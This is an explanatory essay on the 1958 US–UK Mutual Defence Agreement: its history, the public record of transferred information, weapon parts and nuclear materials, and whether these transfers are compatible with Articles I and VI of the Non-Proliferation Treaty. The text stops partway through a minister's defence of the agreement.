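# US–UK nuclear transfers, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the renewals of the Mutual Defence Agreement

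## The two treaties and the dispute between them

The Mutual Defence Agreement (MDA) is a 1958 treaty under which the United States and the United Kingdom exchange secret nuclear information, nuclear materials and equipment for military use. The U.S. Department of Energy, in *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), calls it the most comprehensive agreement of its kind the United States has with any country. The two countries work together on atomic weapons, nuclear propulsion for naval vessels, and countering the spread of nuclear materials to terrorists and other non-state groups.

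The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has far more parties. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 191, including North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 remains legally contested. Nearly all of them have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The other five, including the United States and Britain, promised instead not to spread the weapons and to negotiate on giving them up.

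Since at least the 1990s, critics have argued that the Mutual Defence Agreement is hard to reconcile with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US and UK governments disagree. The dispute matters beyond nuclear policy because any agreement that restricts a technology for most states but lets a few supply one another is likely to meet the same complaint. An agreement on AI might have this structure.

### How the United States closed and reopened nuclear sharing

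Britain's claim to American nuclear help predates the US law against giving it. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists set out the steps needed to build a uranium bomb, and by September Britain had become the first state to decide to acquire one, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. But it could not spare the steel or skilled men to build even a pilot plant. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 therefore pooled its effort with the American Manhattan Project and barred either partner from using the bomb against an enemy without the other's consent. In 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war until both sides chose to end it. Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this second agreement.

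Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which took no account of either promise. It is known as the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon, whose original bill allowed some international exchange of scientific information. News of a Soviet spy network in Canada broke in February 1946, while the bill was before Congress, and a section headed "Dissemination of Information" became one headed "Control of Information".

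In its final form, the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) stopped the flow of both knowledge and material. Section 10 created a category of "restricted data", covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission cleared it for publication. Anyone who passed on such data with reason to believe that it would benefit a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. Brown slightly overstates the penalty as death, which a court could impose only for an intent to injure the United States, and only if the jury recommended it. Section 5 barred the Commission from distributing fissionable material to any foreign government. The wartime accords did not override these bans, because under section 8 the Act gave way only to later arrangements that the Senate or Congress had approved, and the Quebec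 terms were an earlier deal between leaders.

A small group of British ministers secretly launched an independent weapons programme in January 1947. Attempts to restore the exchange with the United States made little progress. An accord in the late 1940s allowed the British to receive some technical information, but in February 1950 the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme who had spied for the Soviet Union, ended the small prospect of a joint effort. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) made a narrow exception for certain restricted data, far short of what the British government wanted.

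So Britain built its own bombs, and exploded the first, with a yield of about 25 kilotons, off the west coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. According to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*, it exploded its first successful hydrogen bomb, with a yield of 1.8 megatons, over Christmas Island in the Pacific on 8 November 1957. The tests had a diplomatic purpose as well as a military one. RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy* explains that Britain hoped to restart weapons cooperation with the Americans by showing what it could do alone, and that it had to finish testing before a possible moratorium made further explosions politically untenable.

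Sputnik and the friendship between Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, and President Eisenhower probably did more than Britain's hydrogen bomb to make Washington willing to collaborate. The Soviet Union launched its first Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and the American defence establishment suddenly felt vulnerable. Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower proposing that the two countries pool their efforts. Within weeks he was in Washington, where Eisenhower promised to encourage close collaboration between their scientists. They met in October, before Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test. The British tests still mattered, because they made Britain eligible under a condition that Congress wrote into law the following summer.

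That law amended the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the successor to the McMahon Act. The text of 2 July 1958 allowed the president to authorise several kinds of transfer to another nation, each with its own condition (U.S. Congress, 1958).

| What the president could authorise | Condition specific to that transfer |
|---|---|
| Non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons | The recipient has made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons |
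| Other secret non-nuclear parts of weapon systems | The transfer will not contribute significantly to the recipient's ability to design or make weapons |
| Nuclear material for atomic weapons | The recipient has made substantial progress, and needs the material to improve its weapon capability |
| Restricted data about atomic weapons | The recipient has made substantial progress, and needs the data to improve its weapon capability |
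| Military reactors, with fuel and data for them | None |

No category of permitted transfer covered complete weapons, and some conditions applied to all of them. The president had to determine that the transfer would promote American defence without unreasonable risk to it, and the recipient had to be contributing materially to mutual defence under an international arrangement. Each agreement also had to be before Congress for sixty days (thirty during the 1958 session), during which the two houses could block it.

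The statute named no country and did not define "substantial progress", but in the summer of 1958 Britain was the only American ally that had exploded a nuclear device. The condition was awkward because a state could get help with the bomb under these provisions only if it had already got a long way without it.

British and American experts began work before the vote. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Macmillan's 1958 talks with Eisenhower records the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saying that time was short and that the experts should begin before final approval. The two governments signed the MDA on 3 July, one day after the amendment became law, and it entered into force on 4 August.

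The preamble to the UK Government's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1958) repeats the American condition almost word for word, stating that both countries "have made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The original articles provided for the exchange of classified information, including information needed to improve the other side's weapon design, and for the sale to Britain of one complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine. Article V ruled out transferring atomic weapons. A year later the parties added Article III bis, which covers weapon parts and nuclear materials.

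Macmillan had called all this "the great prize". It was an exception to the rule, still in the U.S. Code, that officials may exchange restricted data with other nations only where the statute specifically authorises it.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments began signing the NPT in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968, ten years after the MDA. The NPT entered into force in March 1970, and the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

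The treaty divides its members into two classes by date. Article IX (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. The first class is effectively closed, because changing the definition would require an amendment approved by a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

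Britain's 1952 nuclear test counted towards the "substantial progress" that American law required, and it later gave Britain the privileged status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the most. They agreed not to make, acquire or receive nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them. They also agreed to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civil nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states did not have to open their nuclear activities to inspection.

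In return, the treaty offers the non-nuclear-weapon states help with civil nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament talks. Article IV recognises the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to do so must share equipment, materials and knowledge. The promise of talks was hard won, according to the Acronym Institute's *Mutual Defence Agreement and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, legal advice by the lawyers Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin from July 2004. A draft of August 1967 mentioned an end to the arms race only in the preamble. India, Brazil, Canada, the Scandinavian countries and others pressed for a commitment in the body of the treaty, and Sweden then insisted on a broader one.

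A long-standing complaint is that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the treaty. Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, writes that structural inequality and these states' failure to meet their disarmament obligations have long strained the treaty. Complaints about the MDA have also come up at Review Conferences, where the parties meet, normally every five years, to examine how the treaty is working.

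Two articles are central to the dispute. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the five nuclear-weapon states and contains two bans. Under the transfer ban, each state promises not to transfer "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", or control of them, to "any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. Under the assistance ban, each promises "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire such weapons. The transfer ban therefore applies even when the recipient is Britain, but it covers only the weapons or devices themselves and control of them. The assistance ban covers almost any kind of help, but only when it is given to a state outside the five.

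Article VI commits every party, nuclear-armed or not, to "pursue negotiations in good faith". The talks must cover "effective measures" for stopping the nuclear arms race soon and achieving nuclear disarmament, as well as a treaty for general disarmament under international control. The article sets no deadline and does not mention transfers.

### The dispute

Critics argue that two countries with a duty to negotiate away their nuclear arsenals should not help each other improve them. Chamberlain, Butler and Andrews (2004), in *US-UK nuclear weapons collaboration under the Mutual Defence Agreement*, concluded that the MDA is hard to reconcile with Britain's NPT commitments, and Singh and Chinkin advised a month later that renewing it was arguably a breach, chiefly of Article VI. Twenty-seven members of Parliament have since signed the UK Parliament's *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024), a motion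 stating that an indefinite commitment to collaborate on nuclear weapons violates both Article I and Article VI. British ministers and officials reply that the two countries transfer nothing the NPT forbids. Geoff Hoon, then defence secretary, argued in Hansard (2001) that the special nuclear materials (plutonium and enriched uranium) moving between the two countries are neither weapons nor explosive devices, so transferring them does not contravene the treaty. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* of July 2024 makes the same case for the MDA as a whole. On Article VI, the defence official Joe Pitt-Rashid told a House of Lords committee, in the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), that Britain remains committed to pursuing disarmament negotiations in good faith and has always considered the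 two treaties consistent.

In much of this argument, the two sides address different issues. Hoon's answer deals with the objects in transit, not disarmament, while the critics' strongest points concern disarmament and have little to do with any particular shipment. Judging the dispute requires answering four separate questions in order, because each answer limits the reasonable answers to those that follow.

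1. What do the two countries actually transfer? Hoon's defence depends on the difference between nuclear material and a nuclear weapon, so it is only as good as the facts about what crosses the Atlantic. The text of the MDA shows what the governments may send. It does not show what they have sent.

2. What does each article cover? A shipment of weapon parts might fall outside the transfer ban because it is not a weapon, and outside the assistance ban because Britain is a nuclear-weapon state. The same shipment could still count as evidence that neither country is serious about Article VI. Clearing the MDA under one article settles nothing under the other.

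3. What does a renewal do? British officials point out that the MDA is older than the NPT, and the governments plainly broke no NPT promise in 1958. But they have amended the agreement ten times, on the Department of Energy's count, most recently in 2024 to remove its last expiry date. A House of Commons researcher whom Chamberlain and colleagues quote described the 1994 amendment as "a treaty itself". If that is right, each later amendment is a fresh act by governments with NPT obligations, and the age of the original is a weaker defence than it looks.

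4. Who decides? The NPT has no article on settling disputes and names no court to hear them. Its conferences review how the treaty operates, which is a different job from ruling on a breach. A critic could be right on all the earlier points and still need to find a body with the power to say so.

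## Finding out what is transferred

The MDA lists the kinds of information, equipment and material that the two governments may exchange, but leaves almost every quantity, date and price to later arrangements "as may be agreed". An outsider who wants to know what has been transferred has to read the text alongside a scattered public record, which consists of answers to parliamentary questions, one freedom of information reply, a declassified plutonium account and some testimony from officials.

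The agreement's current text is easy to find in *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2024), compiled by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms control experts. Article I requires both governments to apply the American statute's test that a transfer must promote the supplier's defence without unreasonable risk.

### Information

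Article II sets two tests for exchanging information. Under paragraph A, the governments exchange information that they jointly judge necessary for defence planning, training, assessing enemies' capabilities, developing delivery systems or designing military reactors. Under paragraph B, which covers the weapons themselves, the supplying government decides, after consulting the other, whether the information is necessary to improve the recipient's "atomic weapon design, development or fabrication capability". That phrase dates from 1958, apart from one conjunction. The exchange is therefore meant to make each side better at building nuclear weapons, not only to keep old ones safe.

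Ministers have disclosed the subjects of these exchanges but not their content. A 1997 answer in the UK Parliament lists the joint working groups' topics, including warhead physics, warhead electrical components, nuclear materials and "energetic materials", meaning explosives and propellants. A longer list in Hansard (2003) adds the effects of nuclear weapons and "nuclear weapon code development", meaning work on computer models that simulate how a weapon behaves.

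The number of visits gives some idea of the scale. According to ministers' answers collected by Chamberlain and colleagues, 313 staff of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and builds British warheads, travelled to the United States under the MDA in 2002. They went to the weapon design laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and to production plants such as Pantex and Y-12. In the same year, 485 people visited AWE. The ministry kept no record of how many days AWE staff spent on MDA work, and it withheld details of the scientific exchanges on security grounds.

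Information is probably the most balanced channel. When a peer suggested in 2024 that the MDA was largely one-way, the defence official Joe Pitt-Rashid told the International Agreements Committee that AWE's physicists and engineers were one of Britain's most obvious contributions. He said that each country has a separate community of weapon scientists who can take a fresh look at the other's problems, and that this is very hard to put a value on.

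### Naval propulsion

Article III originally let the United States sell Britain one submarine reactor plant. It now lets each government sell naval reactor plants, parts, reactor cores and fuel to the other, and share the information needed to design, build, run and dispose of them. Each may also supply enriched uranium for naval fuel at a fair market price or, for types of uranium with no commercial market, at an agreed price.

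The article has allowed transfers in both directions only since the 2024 amendment. Pitt-Rashid told the committee that Britain has no current plan to send propulsion technology to the United States, so the known transfers are to Britain. He said that Britain's next class of missile submarine, the Dreadnought, will make great use of American technology, although its reactor is a British design. Neither government has published a list of what it has supplied under the article.

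### Weapon parts

Paragraph A of Article III bis commits the United States to supply Britain with two classes of part, which the UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (1959) defined. The first, "non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons", covers parts that are specially designed for a weapon and are not in general use in other products. The second covers other parts of a weapon system that contain or reveal secret atomic information. Neither class includes parts that contain special nuclear material. The stated purpose of supplying both is to improve Britain's "state of training and operational readiness", a more modest aim than the one in Article II.

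No paragraph specifically mentions parts going the other way. But paragraph D commits Britain to supply "equipment" to the United States, and the 1959 definition of equipment includes both classes of part. The UK Government's 2024 memorandum to Parliament mentions only the transfer of non-nuclear components "to the UK", yet some do travel in the opposite direction. The Ministry of Defence (2024) gave these counts in a freedom of information reply:

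| Year | Parts sent from US to UK | Parts sent from UK to US |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 128 | 14 |
| 2021 | 271 | 25 |
| 2022 | 302 | 31 |
| 2023 | 254 | 38 |
| Total | 955 | 108 |

The Nuclear Information Service, a British group that investigates the UK's nuclear weapons programme, used the same total in a briefing that July. Salisbury CND's *Briefing on US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024) repeats the group's description of the 955 items as non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. This description is slightly too narrow, because the ministry's figures also include parts of weapon systems.

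Britain received nearly nine parts for every one it sent. The ratio is little guide to their importance, because the ministry counted single items, so a small connector counts the same as a large assembly. The requester had asked what the parts were for. The ministry replied that finding out would exceed the cost limit for such requests, and that other exemptions might apply even if the cost were within the limit.

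One known piece of American hardware on British warheads is the Mk4A aeroshell, the casing that protects a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Britain finished in 2023 refurbishing its warheads to fit this US-supplied shell. The ministry has not said whether any of the 955 items were aeroshells.

### Nuclear materials

Three paragraphs of Article III bis deal with nuclear material going to Britain. Under paragraph A, the United States supplies material for use in atomic weapons or for research on them, once it has determined that Britain needs the material to improve its weapon capability. Paragraph B covers material for other military facilities, such as reactors. Paragraph C covers enriched uranium and enrichment services for any military purpose. Under paragraph D, Britain supplies nuclear material for American military purposes.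 None of the paragraphs sets an upper limit.

The best-documented exchange is a barter that ran from 1960 to 1979. Britain gave 5.37 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. These figures appear in Fandom's *1958 US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement*, a volunteer-written wiki page that cites the defence ministry. The page is a weak source for such numbers, but the ministry's own totals support the plutonium figure.

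Those totals come from the UK Government's *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, which traces the plutonium that entered and left AWE's main site up to March 1999. Recorded removals totalled 13.61 tonnes. Of this, 7.50 tonnes went to other British sites, 0.20 tonnes went into weapon tests, and 0.47 tonnes went to the United States under a heading separate from the barter. The remaining 5.44 tonnes, which covers the barter and waste, is close to the wiki's figure.

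Aldermaston sent 0.47 tonnes of plutonium to the United States and received the same amount from it. The two countries may have swapped different grades, or the same material may have gone out and come back. The Ministry of Defence has kept both transfers classified.

Even the government's knowledge has gaps. In 1999, the plutonium in the stockpile plus all the plutonium recorded as leaving Aldermaston came to 0.29 tonnes more than the site had recorded receiving. The ministry called this discrepancy reasonable given the age of the records. It had less confidence in records from before the mid-1960s, a period that includes the first years of the barter.

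Some of the bartered plutonium came from civil power reactors. According to Hansard (1989), Britain sent it before 1971 in exchange for enriched uranium, on the understanding that the Americans would put it to civil use. Hansard (1995) records an American assurance from 1964 that this plutonium would not go into US weapons. Outsiders cannot check this because the quantity is classified. The MDA would also complicate any check, because paragraph E lets a recipient that has mixed supplied material with its own use it for something else, provided it keeps an equivalent amount of its own for the original purpose. The recipient therefore does not have to track a particular batch of plutonium.

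British governments used to keep even the totals secret. In 1982 a minister told Parliament that successive governments had by custom not disclosed details of such transactions (Hansard, 1982). Two years later Margaret Thatcher refused to reveal what share of the plutonium had come from each type of reactor, because the answer could help someone calculate the total, and from that the amount of highly enriched uranium Britain had received for defence (Hansard, 1984). The total was public by 1996, after the United States asked to publish it and Britain agreed (Hansard, 1996).

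Few figures exist for more recent decades. Geoff Hoon also stated in Hansard (2001) that there had been no "formal exchanges" of plutonium for highly enriched uranium since 1980. His statement does not rule out purchases, enrichment services or other swaps. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ongoing transfers of weapon materials between the United States and the United Kingdom* (2016) estimates that Britain received at least 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium between 1958 and 1993. If that is right, nearly half came from outside the barter.

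Continued flights suggest that the transfers also continued. According to the same page, the defence ministry acknowledged 23 flights carrying defence nuclear material over about five years, all between Britain and the United States, but withheld the mass and physical form of the cargo. For an earlier period, January 1993 to August 1999, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament counted 15 flights into Britain and 32 out.

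There were twice as many flights out as in, which looks odd given the count of weapon parts. British dependence on American enrichment may explain some of the imbalance. Declassified UK, an investigative news site, reports that Britain cannot enrich uranium to the level its submarine reactors need. It must either buy the material from the United States or send low-enriched uranium there for further enrichment. The second option would require an outward journey as well as a return.

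Tritium is a more constant need, because half of any stock decays in about twelve years. Britain used to make its own in the Chapelcross reactors in Scotland, which closed in 2004 according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom*. Declassified UK has reported that Britain now has to replenish its stock from the United States.

### Complete weapons and Trident missiles

The scope of Article V's ban on transferring atomic weapons depends on the original treaty's definition of the term, which the United Nations' *Co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense purposes* (1959) reproduces. An atomic weapon is a device using atomic energy whose main purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device, or to help develop one. The definition excludes the means of transporting or propelling the device if they are separable from it. The MDA's ban therefore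 covers a warhead but not a missile without its warhead.

Britain gets its Trident missiles under the Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963, not under the MDA as people often assume. The two governments made the agreement for an earlier missile, Polaris, and later amended it to cover Trident. British Pugwash's *Aspects of UK Nuclear Weapons Possession* notes that the missiles are American-made and that Britain leases them. The Federation of American Scientists records that the two treaties also have separate working groups.

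The confusion is understandable, because "Trident" can mean the missile or the whole weapon system. Britain makes the warheads at AWE, with information, parts and materials that may come through the MDA. The submarine's reactor also draws on the MDA. President Biden linked the two treaties in his message to Congress in the White House's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), describing the MDA as consistent with American commitments on Britain's Trident system. Even so, objections to the missile lease concern the Polaris Sales Agreement, and ending the MDA would not by itself end the lease.

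### What outsiders cannot check

The public evidence is most precise for plutonium transferred decades ago and for the number of weapon parts transferred recently, and scarcest for information and naval technology.

| Item | MDA article | Direction | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information for defence plans, training, delivery systems and military reactors | II A | Both ways | Some working-group subjects; visitor numbers for 2002 |
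| Information to improve weapon design and manufacture | II B | Both ways | Subject headings such as warhead physics; no content |
| Naval reactors, parts, fuel and related information | III | Both ways on paper; no current plan for UK to US | Officials' general descriptions; no list or quantities |
| Non-nuclear parts of weapons and weapon systems | III bis A | US to UK | 955 items, 2020–2023; types undisclosed |
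| The same kinds of part, as "equipment" | III bis D | UK to US | 108 items, 2020–2023; types undisclosed |
| Nuclear material for weapons, reactors and other military uses | III bis A, B and C | US to UK | 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kg of tritium by barter; estimate of at least 14 tonnes of the uranium in all by 1993; 0.47 tonnes of plutonium by 1999 |
| Nuclear material for US military purposes | III bis D | UK to US | 5.37 tonnes of plutonium by barter; another 0.47 tonnes by 1999 |
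| Complete atomic weapons | V | Excluded | The text of the treaty and officials' statements |

Officials have been reluctant to quantify the exchange. At the Lords hearing in October 2024, Pitt-Rashid agreed that more materials and goods flow into Britain than out of it, but he did not think officials could quantify the difference. They could for at least one category, because his ministry had released its counts of weapon parts six months earlier.

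Pitt-Rashid could not put a figure on the benefit to Britain. He told the committee that the MDA had certainly saved a lot of money over the decades, but that the savings came from all the things Britain had never had to do. When Lord Boateng suggested that the United States was subsidising Britain's nuclear capability, he agreed but said that Britain also subsidised the American programme to some extent. He accepted that the net effect favoured Britain.

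Better records exist, but they are classified. Article VI of the MDA requires each government to control and account adequately for the nuclear material it receives. Biden's message to Congress mentions a separate classified addendum, so some American legislators can see more than the public can. But Britain, as a nuclear-weapon state, keeps its defence plutonium outside international safeguards, and the defence ministry audits the accounts itself.

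Outsiders can confirm that the MDA does not permit the transfer of a complete weapon, and that both governments describe what they transfer as information, parts and materials. They would need access to classified records to confirm that each shipment matched that description.

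## Judging the transfers against Article I

If the two governments have described their exchanges accurately, the exchanges do not breach Article I. The article bans the transfer of nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices, but not of anything short of them, and it bans assistance only to non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States can therefore help Britain design, build and improve its warheads, provided that it never hands one over.

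American officials did not hide the gap. On 24 August 1967, US and Soviet negotiators put forward a shared draft in Geneva, and the State Department sent its embassies in Africa, Asia and Latin America an explanation to pass on to other governments. The *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) describes the two bans separately and mentions no ban on helping another nuclear-weapon state.

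### How the gap got into the treaty

The negotiators argued mainly about NATO, not Britain. In the early 1960s the United States was considering a "multilateral force", a nuclear force that NATO members would own and run together. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) calls this plan a serious stumbling block, because the Soviet Union insisted that states without nuclear weapons should have no access to them. The Soviets worried most about West Germany.

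The early drafts did not prohibit one nuclear power from giving weapons to another. Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, reports that some non-aligned countries noticed this in both the American and Soviet drafts of 1965, and that India asked for a ban on such transfers. Shaker served in the Egyptian delegation during the negotiations, and his history is the fullest account of how the two articles took shape. An early American text in the papers of the National Security Archive likewise limited both bans to "any non-nuclear weapons state or any group of states".

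In the final version, the negotiators widened the transfer ban to "any recipient whatsoever". They kept the assistance ban limited to non-nuclear-weapon states and dropped the reference to groups. They probably widened the transfer ban mainly to rule out a jointly owned NATO force, but the new wording also covered Britain. Since they widened only one of the two bans, the difference is unlikely to be an oversight.

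The NPT's drafters could also have copied broader bans from two earlier treaties, but they chose a narrower one. Shaker traces the word "encourage" in the NPT's assistance ban to the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Parties to that treaty promised not to encourage or take part in a prohibited test by anyone, including a nuclear power. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told the Senate that this would limit American nuclear aid to any country that tested in those environments. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America in 1967, likewise forbade its members to encourage the manufacture of "any nuclear weapon", whoever was making it.

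Shaker attributes this choice to the United States' wish to continue helping Britain with technology, non-nuclear components and "unfabricated" nuclear material, meaning material not yet shaped into weapon parts. Shaker's evidence includes testimony to the Senate by Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who had worked on the treaty's text. Fisher testified in 1969, after governments had begun to sign the treaty. His testimony is good evidence of what the Americans intended, but it cannot show that other countries agreed.

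The complaints that other countries made before the treaty was signed are better evidence of how they understood the text. In May 1968 India, which never joined the treaty, objected at the United Nations that the text let a nuclear-weapon state help another whose weapons were less advanced. Japan, which later joined, said that the lack of a restriction was not an implicit authorisation, and that self-restraint would be in the spirit of the treaty. Both governments disliked this gap but assumed that it existed.

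There is less evidence that Britain lobbied to protect the MDA. The most relevant British intervention in Shaker's account came in October 1967, after Egypt proposed several amendments to close loopholes in Articles I and II. The British representative opposed all of them, arguing that the American and Soviet negotiators had already closed every loophole of practical importance and that further additions would be dangerous. This helped keep the text as it was, but the representative did not mention the MDA in making the argument.

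Britain may not have needed to lobby, because the treaty followed American law. William Foster, who led the US negotiating team, told the West German ambassador in January 1967 that the draft owed more to "the principles of our domestic atomic energy legislation" than to Soviet wishes, according to the American record of the meeting, the State Department's *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967). The 1958 amendment to that legislation had not extended to transfers of complete weapons, and the NPT set the same limit on transfers between nuclear-weapon states.

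### What counts as a nuclear weapon

The NPT does not define "nuclear weapon". The American amendments of March 1966 listed the term among their definitions but left its definition blank. The United States said the treaty needed a definition but technical experts could supply one later. They never did, and Shaker found that in May 1968 delegates were still confused about what the term meant.

West Germany's ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein, had raised the problem at the January 1967 meeting, asking why the draft did not simply say "warhead", since a warhead is of little use without something to carry it. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, replied that "nuclear weapon" had always meant the warhead and never the delivery vehicle. Meeker found some support for this in the phrase "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The word "other" suggests that a nuclear weapon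 must itself be an explosive device. Missiles without warheads, electrical components and uranium are not nuclear explosive devices.

The Americans then made sure the Soviet Union knew how they read the treaty. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear…*, describes how the Americans reduced twelve West German questions to four, wrote out the answers and discussed them with NATO allies in April 1967. Foster gave the document to the Soviet negotiator on 28 April. He took it without comment, and Soviet delegates did not contradict it during the rest of the negotiations. Alberque was not a neutral observer, since he directed NATO's arms control centre when he introduced NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018), a collection of documents from the talks. But his account of this episode agrees with Shaker's.

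The answers went to the Senate with the treaty in July 1968. They begin: "The treaty deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted." They then define "nuclear weapons" as bombs and warheads. Rusk repeated this in testimony, telling senators that the treaty "does not deal with, and therefore does not prohibit" the transfer of delivery vehicles without warheads.

Mason Willrich, a former lawyer at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, read Article I in much the same way in 1968. According to the passages that Singh and Chinkin cite in their advice for the Acronym Institute and two other groups, he thought the drafters meant it to cover "the warhead or bomb" but not delivery and propulsion systems. He also noted that nuclear-weapon states could still "assist" one another in ways that did not amount to a transfer.

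Soviet silence is strong evidence on the meaning of "nuclear weapon", because the American document addressed that point directly, but it is weaker evidence on the MDA as a whole. The four questions concerned delivery vehicles, joint planning, American weapons stationed in Europe and a possible European federation. None was about help for Britain's warhead programme, which the document covers only through the general principle that the treaty permits whatever it does not prohibit.

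The American answers also have limited legal weight. The Vienna Convention, which codifies the rules for interpreting treaties, gives priority to the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Drafting history can confirm that reading or settle an ambiguity. Here the drafting history and the ordinary meaning agree, so their order of priority makes little difference.

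Later practice mostly supports the same reading. In 1975, while Britain was still bartering plutonium for American enriched uranium, the first Review Conference declared that all parties had faithfully observed Articles I and II. But non-aligned states later called on the nuclear-weapon states to refrain from nuclear sharing "among themselves", the Acronym Institute reported.

### Five items tested against both bans

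The table applies the American definition to five items that the United States might send to Britain. The last column shows how the assistance ban would apply to each item if it went to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

| Item | Transfer ban, any recipient | Assistance ban, if Britain receives it | Assistance ban, if a non-nuclear-weapon state receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete warhead | Breach | Does not apply | Breach |
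| Non-nuclear component of a warhead | No breach | Does not apply | Breach if it helps the state make or acquire a weapon |
| Enriched uranium | No breach | Does not apply | Breach if supplied for weapons; no breach if supplied for peaceful use under safeguards |
| Warhead design | No breach | Does not apply | Breach |
| Missile without a warhead | No breach | Does not apply | No breach on the American reading |

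The complete warhead is the only item that the United States could not send to Britain, even as a loan or lease. Britain can lease Trident missiles, but not the warheads to go on them. Egypt wanted to add the words "in any form whatsoever" so that the treaty would clearly cover gifts, sales and temporary transfers. The American and Soviet negotiators refused, saying that the text already ruled out transfers in any form.

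The transfer ban does not cover a warhead design, because information is not an explosive device, even though a design may be worth more to a weapons programme than a crate of components. The negotiators knew that information could matter. The Soviet draft of 1965 would have prohibited passing on information about the use of nuclear weapons, but the final treaty omitted that clause. Article I therefore applies to the design only through the assistance ban, which does not cover help to Britain.

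Article I applies in the same way to uranium for a British warhead and uranium for a British submarine. The purpose is crucial when the recipient is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and military uses other than weapons, such as Australia's planned submarines, are harder to judge.

The missile is the only item in the table that the United States could supply to a non-nuclear-weapon state for a nuclear role. Meeker told the West Germans that European countries could jointly own and pay for delivery vehicles as long as the warheads stayed under arrangements like those already in place. Article I therefore gives little support to objections to the Trident lease, which in any case falls under a different agreement.

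The transfer ban also covers control over nuclear weapons. This matters for American bombs on British F-35A aircraft, but much less for the MDA. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2014), the Labour MP Jeremy Corbyn doubted that Britain could fire its nuclear weapons without active American participation. The minister replied that only the prime minister could authorise their use and that the United States had no technical means of overriding the order. Even if Corbyn were right, this might not amount to a transfer of control, because the power to block a weapon's use does not include the power to use it. When Knappstein asked whether West Germany could veto the firing of American weapons from its soil, Meeker said that a veto was the opposite of a transfer.

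### What ministers have argued

On 23 April 2001 Geoff Hoon told Corbyn that Britain's obligations under the NPT were "fully compatible" with the MDA (Hansard (2001)). Hoon gave no reasons. Another Labour MP, Llew Smith, then asked for the material behind this answer. Hoon replied on 2 May that copies of both treaties were already in the Commons library, quoted Article I and argued that special nuclear materials are neither weapons nor devices (Hansard).

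Hoon was right that uranium and plutonium fall outside the transfer ban, but that alone does not show that sending them complies with Article I. Supplying enriched uranium for a non-nuclear-weapon state's bomb programme would plainly breach the assistance ban, even though the uranium is not a weapon. Hoon's conclusion also depends on Britain being a nuclear-weapon state, but the answer did not mention this or deal with weapon parts or design information. Hoon concluded that the transfers "do not contravene the NPT", although the argument concerned only one article.

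In the 2014 debate, an MP objected that passing nuclear technology between Britain and the United States must breach a treaty against proliferation, because they are separate sovereign states. David Lidington, a Foreign Office minister, responded with a fuller defence, giving three reasons why the transfers did not breach the treaty.

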